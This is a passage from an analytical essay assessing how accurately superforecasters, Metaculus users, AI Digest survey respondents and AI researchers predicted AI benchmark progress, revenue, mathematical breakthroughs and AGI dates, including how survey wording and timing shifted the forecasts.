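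| Forecast of the MATH score for 2025 | Median |
|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | 52% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 88% |
| Metaculus, June 2023 | 92% |
| Result by 1 January 2025 | 94.8% |

Every forecast was too low, and the errors shrank from about 43 points to 7 and then 3, partly because a score cannot go above 100%. In terms of mistakes, users in July 2022 expected the best system to get 12 of every 100 problems wrong, and it got about 5 wrong. By June 2023, seven months into the surge, they expected 8, which was closer but still slightly too high.

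### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and closed a month before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. They recorded forecasts, argued with one another, and then revised them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chance that each group had put on the progress that occurred:

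| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages make the forecasts look worse than they were. In the first three rows, the threshold is the score that AI actually reached, so a calibrated forecaster would average about 50%, not 100%. For the Olympiad question, forecasters predicted a year, and the question has resolved only because AI won gold early, so it has the bias that Lehmann described.

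Without the Olympiad, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts. If the three tests were independent, calibrated forecasters would do as badly as the superforecasters about one time in 120, and as badly as the experts about one time in eight. If the tests were perfectly correlated, and so amounted to a single test, the chances would be about one in eight and three in ten. The actual chances are somewhere between these figures. The superforecasters probably expected too little, while the experts may have been unlucky.

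The superforecasters' early forecasts had been much further off. They were 95% sure that the MATH score would be below 55% in 2024, when Minerva had already scored about 50% or would within days. They raised their estimates a lot during the tournament, but their final forecasts were still too low, even though one participant had cited Hypermind's failure on MATH as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

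In August 2023, when Metaculus users already knew about GPT-4, they gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. Both scores fell just short of that percentile. These predictions show that forecasters during the surge had abandoned the low expectations of the previous autumn.

XPT participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less by 2024 than it did. The median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters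 in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Their better record on AI therefore doesn't prove that they understood it better. They may have just been more hopeful about their own subject.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, and there is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, though not the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The algorithms' success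 is therefore a poor guide to how they would have done on MATH, where the record went from 7% to 50% in a day.

### Metaculus before the surge

Results from Hypermind and the XPT both suggest that forecasters expected too little of AI. The early Metaculus record is more mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a July 2021 analysis that found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much. On 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, the typical forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would see 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. However, half of the resolved yes-or-no questions ran for 77 days or less, and sometimes a score failed to improve because nobody had tried to improve it.

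The Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.2027, almost exactly what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have expected, so a reviewer who looked only at that score would have missed the shortfall.

The same analysis also looked at 16 questions about quantities. Eight came out faster than forecast and eight slower, so the forecasts weren't biased in either direction. But the users were far too confident. Only two of the sixteen results fell in the middle half of the forecast range, where eight should have. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about one time in 480.

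Prieto's own analysis covers a later tournament, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. Taken together, the results were spread evenly over the percentiles of the forecasts, as they would be if the forecasts were well calibrated. But when Prieto separated the questions by subject, the analysis showed errors in opposite directions that had offset each other. Users had expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as technology companies' share prices, were slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain.

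Prieto doubted, with good reason, that this supports the view that AI does better on tests than in the world, although it appears to. The computing questions were largely about a ranking of the world's biggest supercomputers, many of them used for physics simulations rather than AI. Counts of new papers over six months depend partly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

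The forecasts were not very informative either. About 70% of them scored better than spreading probability evenly over every possible answer, but their average log score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. When users expected too much, they usually missed by a wide margin, with the result falling below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th.

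### The survey that o3 interrupted

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the education project AI Digest ran a survey asking people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions and the 421 respondents, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the final results.

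Only about a third of the forecasts were made during the surge. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people with a score answered before o3 and 275 after. The respondents came mostly through social media and AI Digest's newsletter. They already had high expectations for AI, and half thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030.

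The table gives the median of all forecasts, made both before and after o3. The last column shows how many of the respondents who gave an 80% range had the result inside it.

| Question | Level during the survey | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 | Ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
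| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |
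| OpenAI rates a model "medium" or higher for cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% chance | Yes | |
| OpenAI rates a model "medium" or higher for acting autonomously | Low | 65% chance | Yes | |
| OpenAI rates a model "high" or higher for biological, chemical and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% chance | Yes | |
| OpenAI rates a model "high" or higher for persuasion | Medium | 40% chance | Void | |

The median FrontierMath forecast was within a point of the result, but it combined earlier forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. Epoch AI puts the median before o3 was announced about 30 points below the result, at roughly 10%, and the median afterwards about 10 points above it, at roughly 50%. o3's reported score of 24% exceeded the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over. The combined median was close because AI Digest's survey was open both before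 and after the o3 announcement on 20 December.

The news of o3 raised forecasts slightly too much, but left them much closer to the actual score. Different people responded before and after the announcement, so some of the change may come from who answered when. OpenAI had also measured the announced 24% itself, and when Epoch AI later tested o3, the best score was lower, at about 19%. Binksmith and colleagues found that forecasts on the other questions were generally higher after o3 too.

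SWE-bench Verified was the one benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. Respondents argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI's reviewer thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that they failed. One possible reason is that many respondents reasoned from o3's 71.7%, which the organisers did not count because they understood it to be the best of five attempts. The best score they counted in December was 62%.

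On Cybench, by contrast, the survey's starting point was too low. It told respondents that the record was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct figure gives 72%, which would have halved the error. Some respondents also expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

OSWorld forecasts were also too low, by about 13 points. Epoch AI first judged them fairly close, based on a top score of 66.3% that it later corrected to 72.6%. However, the test's maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025, so the best score on the version people were forecasting is unknown. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it covers five of the seven problems and leaves out some of the strongest models of late 2025.

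The largest error was in the forecast of the three companies' combined revenue, which was nearly twice the median forecast. Here too the survey gave respondents an old figure, taken partly from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the old figure explains around 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year, which hardly anyone expected. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came closer. It predicted revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI alone, and the company reached about $20 billion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

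Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show that the general pattern depended little on o3. Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third among the respondents, answered on 13 December, a week before the o3 announcement. Her review on Planned Obsolescence reports that she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, while her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. She noted that this is the reverse of the usual view, that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use.

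Public concern did not rise nearly as much as respondents expected. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses to alarm people within the year.

The forecasts' average score depends heavily on how one question about OpenAI's risk ratings was resolved. OpenAI assigns these ratings itself, and it changed the system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the question on biological risk as well as the one on persuasion. The biological question counts as a yes in the final results, because later models seemed to meet the old definition. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 with that question included, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and 0.14 without it.

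### Well-calibrated ranges, but few outcomes

The ranges that respondents gave for their answers are the closest thing to a direct test of calibration at the end of the surge. They gave 684 ranges at 80% confidence across the five benchmarks, and about 81% of these contained the actual score, very close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration.

But those 684 ranges were tested against only five results, and the five are correlated. If their correlation were 0.375, as in the earlier example of twenty milestones, they would be equivalent to two independent tests. If 2025 had brought one more breakthrough like o3, or one fewer, most of the ranges might have missed the results. Fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

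The evidence on bias is just as thin, and it varies by subject. On the benchmarks, four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. At least four of five would fall on the same side by chance more than a third of the time. On revenue, only 58% of the forecast ranges contained the result and the median forecast was far too low, so those forecasts were both overconfident and biased. Forecasts of public concern were biased in the other direction, too high.

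Superforecasters' predictions were too low in 2022, and those of AI Digest's respondents were about right two years later. This doesn't show that forecasters learned from their mistakes, because the two groups were different kinds of people. Readers of an AI newsletter who expect HLMI by 2030 might have done well in 2022 too, since a group that always expects fast progress will look calibrated in a fast year. The much broader LEAP panel was still too low on mathematics and programming in 2025, after everyone had seen o3.

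Accuracy on benchmarks also doesn't settle who is right about the longer term. Survey respondents who expected HLMI in 2030 were about right on the scores, which the AI Futures Project observed would naively suggest that HLMI is on course for that year. But respondents who expected it later did just as well, or very slightly better. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was likewise unrelated to their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

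AI Digest ran the survey again in January 2026, asking about the end of this year. A second set of results, from a year with different models, will be available within weeks.

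## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Digest's survey probably attracted people already interested in forecasting AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, instead invites people who publish AI research to take its surveys, whether or not they care about forecasting. It asked them nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey closed about four months before ChatGPT's release and the next ran in October 2023, so comparing the two shows how researchers' expectations changed in the first year of the surge.

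### How the survey works

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts listed people who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, about 92%, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a fuller journal version has the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, all from two of the six venues. Its narrower sample hardly affects comparisons between the two surveys' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because in 2023 respondents from those two venues gave almost the same date as the others.

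The most concrete questions were about 39 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a hit song and proving new theorems. Each respondent received four, so each task got around 250 answers. Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. This wording makes the forecasts hard to score, since a task can be feasible for years before anyone attempts it.

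AI Impacts asked about dates using two framings, which it assigned to respondents at random. Half of them got the fixed-probabilities framing and gave the number of years until the chance of success reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the fixed-years framing and gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI). Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

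AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve gives that person's probability, F₁(t) for the first person, that the event will have happened by year t. The combined forecast is the average of all N curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The survey's "median year" is the year in which F(t), the average of the respondents' probabilities, reaches 50%. This is usually not the date the middle respondent would have given. Suppose half of the researchers are sure something will happen by 2030 and the other half are sure it won't happen before 2100. The average then stays at 50% for seventy years, and a few people changing their minds could move the median year by decades.

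### Thirteen years in one interval

| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median forecast year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months. Grace and colleagues tested this later change among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing and found it far too large to be explained by chance.

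The date researchers gave in 2023 was roughly the one that an earlier set of experts had given before modern language models existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The two surveys sampled different groups and defined the term differently, so the comparison is rough.

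Forecasts for the individual tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the 39 tasks in both 2022 and 2023. The median year moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year earlier. The change was smaller than for HLMI partly because the task forecasts were shorter. Researchers expected most of the tasks within ten years, so a one-year change was at least a tenth of the wait. But the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24, so researchers still seem to have revised their general expectations proportionally more than their specific ones.

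Grace and colleagues compared the forecast dates for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later, which looks even less like a surge of optimism. The headline forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) doesn't show that researchers had been pushing back the dates for many of the tasks machines would have to do before reaching it.

Some of those delays, however, are a product of the method. AI Impacts kept asking about every task from 2016, including any that AI had already mastered. Respondents in 2023 could only give a number of years from then, and the fitted curves start on the day of the survey. If researchers in 2016 expected a task by 2021 and AI achieved it in 2020, the 2023 survey would still give it a date after 2023, so the forecast would appear to have moved later. This could have affected several tasks, since about a quarter of those in the 2016 survey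 had a median year before 2022.

The date has passed for only one of the HLMI forecasts in the table. Researchers in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive, which is almost no evidence about whether their later dates are accurate.

### How much the wording matters

In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away among those given the fixed-years framing. If AI Impacts had used only one framing, its headline date would have been 2040 or 2057. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year fall that made the survey famous.

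*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the survey data, shows the effect in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, and their median answer was 20. It asked others for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. The two groups were random halves of the same population, so they presumably held the same beliefs on average, and at least one of the medians must be an inaccurate measure of those beliefs.

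Asking researchers for the probability of a milestone within a fixed number of years usually produces later dates than asking when it will reach a given probability, but not always. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a median of ten years until AI had a 50% chance of being able to write a Top 40 song, but gave only a 27.5% chance that it could do so within ten years. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) compared ten such pairs and found that asking for a probability gave later dates for five tasks, the same date for three and earlier dates for two.

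Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecasts far more. HLMI covers every task, while full automation of labour means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. The median year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, 69 years later, although the two should arrive at about the same time because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Respondents also expected the automation of surgeons and AI researchers to come after HLMI, even though machines that could do every task would be able to do theirs.

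Grace and colleagues did not know why the gap was so large but suggested several possible reasons. Before answering the question about labour, respondents had to consider four specific jobs and name one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may have been thinking of physical work, or of when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked to ignore adoption. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. A third method gave an earlier date than either question. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, and extended that rate into the future. At that rate, the median subfield would reach human-level performance in 19 years, or about 2042.

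Adamczewski combined the two questions into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski also took the median of the individual curves instead of their average, though with very little confidence that this was better. Replacing the gamma distribution with curves that pass exactly through each person's three points made little difference. Most of the change from 2047 to 2073 must come from including the question about occupations, which reporters had mentioned far less often than the one about tasks.

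Including both questions corrects a bias in how people quoted the survey, but it doesn't make 2073 a better estimate of when machines will be able to do everything. When two questions about nearly the same event get answers 69 years apart, a date in between is a compromise that perhaps few people in either group would defend. Adamczewski more usefully recommended showing how much researchers disagreed instead of quoting a single year. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1% and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%, so no single outcome could show that both quarters were well calibrated.

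Despite these problems, we can be fairly confident that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, though much less confident that they expected it in 2047. AI Impacts used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so the wording cannot explain why the answers moved. Even the framing that produced the later forecast in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, which was shorter than the combined forecast from 2022.

### Who answered

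Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the 2023 survey. If those with strong views about AI were more likely to reply, the results would not represent the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this as a known weakness of expert surveys, which may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, replies that a 15% response rate is normal or even high for a survey of this size. An earlier analysis of other surveys suggests a rate of about 10% when the invitation goes to more than 20,000 people, and a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. AI Impacts also tried to attract people with no special interest in the subject. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes.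 AI Impacts decided to pay everyone after testing the offer on a small group, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

AI Impacts' comparison of respondents with non-respondents is better evidence about bias than its normal response rate, since other surveys could be biased too. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would probably make the combined date less than a year earlier, a small change compared with the effect of the questions' wording.

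The missing industry researchers are a greater concern, because some of them work at the companies that build the most advanced models and see results before the public does. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between most such characteristics and the dates respondents gave, but a company's few best-informed employees would hardly affect the result of that test.

AI Impacts also notes that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. This is good evidence that enthusiasts and campaigners did not dominate the survey. It also means that many forecasts were quick guesses by people with no particular skill at forecasting, which may be why the wording of the questions had such a large effect.

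### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

In February 2023, six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore checked its median forecasts for 32 tasks in the fixed-probabilities framing by judging whether each task had become feasible. Because "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year to do the work, the check covered forecasts for the first five and a half years.

Researchers had expected about nine of the tasks by then, and Levermore judged that ten had happened. The Brier score was 0.19 (lower is better). To see whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, Levermore recalculated the score as if they had given different dates:

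| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| 1.5 times as long or 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

On this evidence, researchers in 2016 had no clear tendency to predict dates that were too early or too late. They also had some idea of which tasks would come first, since shuffling the dates made the score much worse.

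The score is less impressive than it looks. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored about 0.21, although nobody in 2016 knew the total. Levermore also rounded the forecasts to 10%, 50% or 90% instead of estimating the exact probability, and had to judge what laboratories could do from what they had made public. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15. If the true number was 15, the researchers had greatly underestimated progress.

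Errors in different fields may also have cancelled out. Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and controlling robots. The check shows that the researchers' forecasts were reasonable before the surge, but it appeared on 1 March 2023, two weeks before GPT-4, so it covers almost none of the progress made during the surge.

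### Ten tasks from the 2023 survey

The table below covers ten of the 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues give exact waiting times only for the six slowest, which are plotted on a chart in the paper's appendix. For the other tasks, the table gives the latest year consistent with the paper's description of the results. "Open" means the date has not passed and AI has not clearly met the survey's wording.

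| Task | 50% chance by | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a set of specifications | 2028 or earlier | Almost certainly feasible |
| Download an open language model and improve its score on a benchmark by further training | 2028 or earlier | Almost certainly feasible |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2028 or earlier | Open |
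| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2033 or earlier | Almost certainly feasible |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2033 or earlier | Open |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 | Open |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Open |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 | Open |
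| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | Partly achieved |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Achieved in 2026 |

Three of the verdicts are inferred from harder tasks that AI has done. Agents that can write a web browser and a compiler from precise specifications should also be able to build a payment site from specifications. By the end of 2025, AI was scoring above an expert's reference solution on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and improving a small model's score is not an unusually hard research problem. AI got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, so it could very likely also match the best students in the Putnam.

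Replicating a study or writing a paper takes longer than solving the problems in RE-Bench, so RE-Bench scores don't show whether AI can do either. AI has proved many results that mathematicians wanted, but the theorem task also requires it to choose which theorems are worth proving, and to do so routinely and without help.

The physical tasks are the hardest to judge. Companies have shown robots folding clothes, but a video of a robot slowly folding a shirt doesn't show that it can match the speed and neatness of a typical employee, as the survey question requires. A timed comparison on a mixed pile of clothes would show whether it can. The wiring task is harder, because a robot would have to work in an unfamiliar building from a one-sentence instruction. Researchers expected these tasks to be feasible by 2033 and 2040, so the forecasts could still be right even if robots can do neither today.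 Levermore found that robotics had fallen behind the 2016 forecasts, which suggests that these dates could prove too early, even though the dates for mathematics proved far too late.

None of the ten dates has passed yet, so counting only the early successes would introduce the bias that Lehmann described. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could calculate the probability that the combined forecast gave to each of the 39 tasks by December 2026. They would still have to decide which tasks are feasible, which for a task like the song would require a blind listening test.

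### The Millennium Prize problem

The researchers' forecast for the last task in the table had by far the largest known error. AI Impacts described the task as solving one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further input from people. In October 2023, researchers expected a 50% chance of this by 2050. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, at the end of the surge, and according to Todd the median estimate among more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054.

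The date had therefore moved slightly later, even though AI improved quickly at mathematics that year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers disagree so widely that a four-year change could easily be noise, but there is no sign that the excitement of the surge made them more optimistic about this task.

OpenAI's AI solved one of the problems in September 2026, 21 months after the later survey. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The computer-checked proof shows that it can, with speeds becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

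The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the agents' method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a strict judge might say the AI had human input. This would probably not change the verdict on the task, because AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October and the survey did not require a Millennium Prize problem.

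The 2023 forecast put the task 27 years away, which was 24 years too long. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, in which a task is feasible once a laboratory could do it within a year. This task may have met that definition as early as 2025.

Researchers can give a median of 24 years and still think an early solution is possible. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 10% after four years and 50% after 24. If their forecast for this task had a similar shape, they gave AI a somewhat less than 10% chance of succeeding by September 2026. The Brier score would then be a little above 0.81, but among 39 tasks we would expect a few such surprises even from calibrated forecasters.

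The researchers probably had sensible reasons for choosing such a late date. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and by 2023 mathematicians had solved only one of them. Researchers also seem to have expected a long delay between AI solving contest problems, which have known answers, and open problems, which may need new ideas. Their forecast date for the Putnam was at least 17 years earlier than their date for the open problem. But AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following year. Todd made the same mistake, and says his own forecast was so low partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems and producing new insights.

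Researchers also misjudged how hard mathematics would be for AI compared with writing. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. AI solved such a problem three years after the survey, so a bestselling AI novel could have come at most three years earlier.

Other experts were still cautious in 2025. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely: a quarter put the chance at around 81% and another quarter at around 30%. The deadline is still 14 years away, but if the median expert spread the 60% evenly over the 15 years, that is only about 4% a year. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the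 breakthrough in mathematics, a prediction Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve the open problem three years after HLMI, so they thought it would be harder for AI than doing every task in every job better and more cheaply than people. AI has now solved the problem but cannot yet do all of those tasks. Because the researchers were wrong about the order as well as the date, the early solution doesn't mean that HLMI will also arrive 24 years early. Moving all their other forecasts forward by the same amount would keep the mistaken order.

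## Whether excitement moved AGI dates more than evidence did

AI researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between mid-2022 and late 2023, but two surveys can't show which events changed their minds. Metaculus users can revise a forecast on any day, so the history of its two main AGI questions is more useful. On the easier question, most of the shift to earlier dates came before ChatGPT. On the harder one, the median date moved about seven years earlier in the five months around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it has stayed near there since.

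### Two definitions of AGI

The easier question opened in January 2020 and asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The original rules, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), require one system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which it has to convince judges that it is human, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
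- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- do better than 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified", so a bundle of separate specialised programs doesn't count. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem.

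The harder question opened in August 2020 and is about the first "general" AI system. Under the rules that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded in March 2026, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. It must also average 90% on MMLU and be able to assemble a model Ferrari, the task that Jacob Steinhardt gave AI a 40% chance of achieving by 2030. An older copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* also includes a programming test, in which the system must solve 90% of interview-level problems on the first attempt.

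Neither definition is close to what most people mean by AGI. In April 2022 a commenter, Ryan Carey, pointed out that a system could do four nearly solved tasks without being able to automate all human work. A company may also have little reason to show that its best model can finish a video game from 1984. In a copy of the questions from between July and October 2026, Metaculus had resolved neither, and the median forecast for weakly general AI was still September 2027. In those months AI earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved a Millennium Prize problem.

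The rules have also become easier to meet. Metaculus dropped a limit on how many SAT papers the weakly general system could have seen in training. The older rules for the general question required at least 75% in every MMLU subject, while the 2026 version sets a requirement only for the average score. Changes like these can make the median forecast date earlier without any news about AI.

Both questions resolve to the date when someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges rule on it much later. A forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI looks too early now, but it could therefore still turn out right.

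### When the medians moved

No single source covers the whole period, so the table combines several. The medians for early 2020 and July 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Those for August 2020, October 2021 and 12 April 2022 come from Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) and the comments below it. They fit the other records of the easier question. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) records several more medians from 2022, and Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) gives the medians for both questions ten days after GPT-4's release. The later figures come from Longterm Wiki and from stored copies of the two Metaculus question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

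| Date of the record | Median, weakly general AI | Median, general AI | Recent event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | GPT-3 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | PaLM and other new models |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | | |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | | Gato |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | | ChatGPT |
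| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | GPT-4 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | |
| 21 and 22 December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | o3 |
| 30 December 2024 | October 2026 | | |
| 22 February 2025 | | April 2030 | |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | | GPT-5 |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 | |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | |

The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved about 19 years earlier in the year before ChatGPT's release, and another two and a half to three years earlier in the five months spanning the release. It then moved later, reversing about half of that second shift by the end of the surge.

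The median for general AI, by contrast, fell from 2040 to about 2033 between October 2022 and March 2023, and every later figure in the table lies between 2030 and 2033. If a passing mood had caused that fall, we would expect the median to have drifted back towards 2040, since people had plenty of time to calm down.

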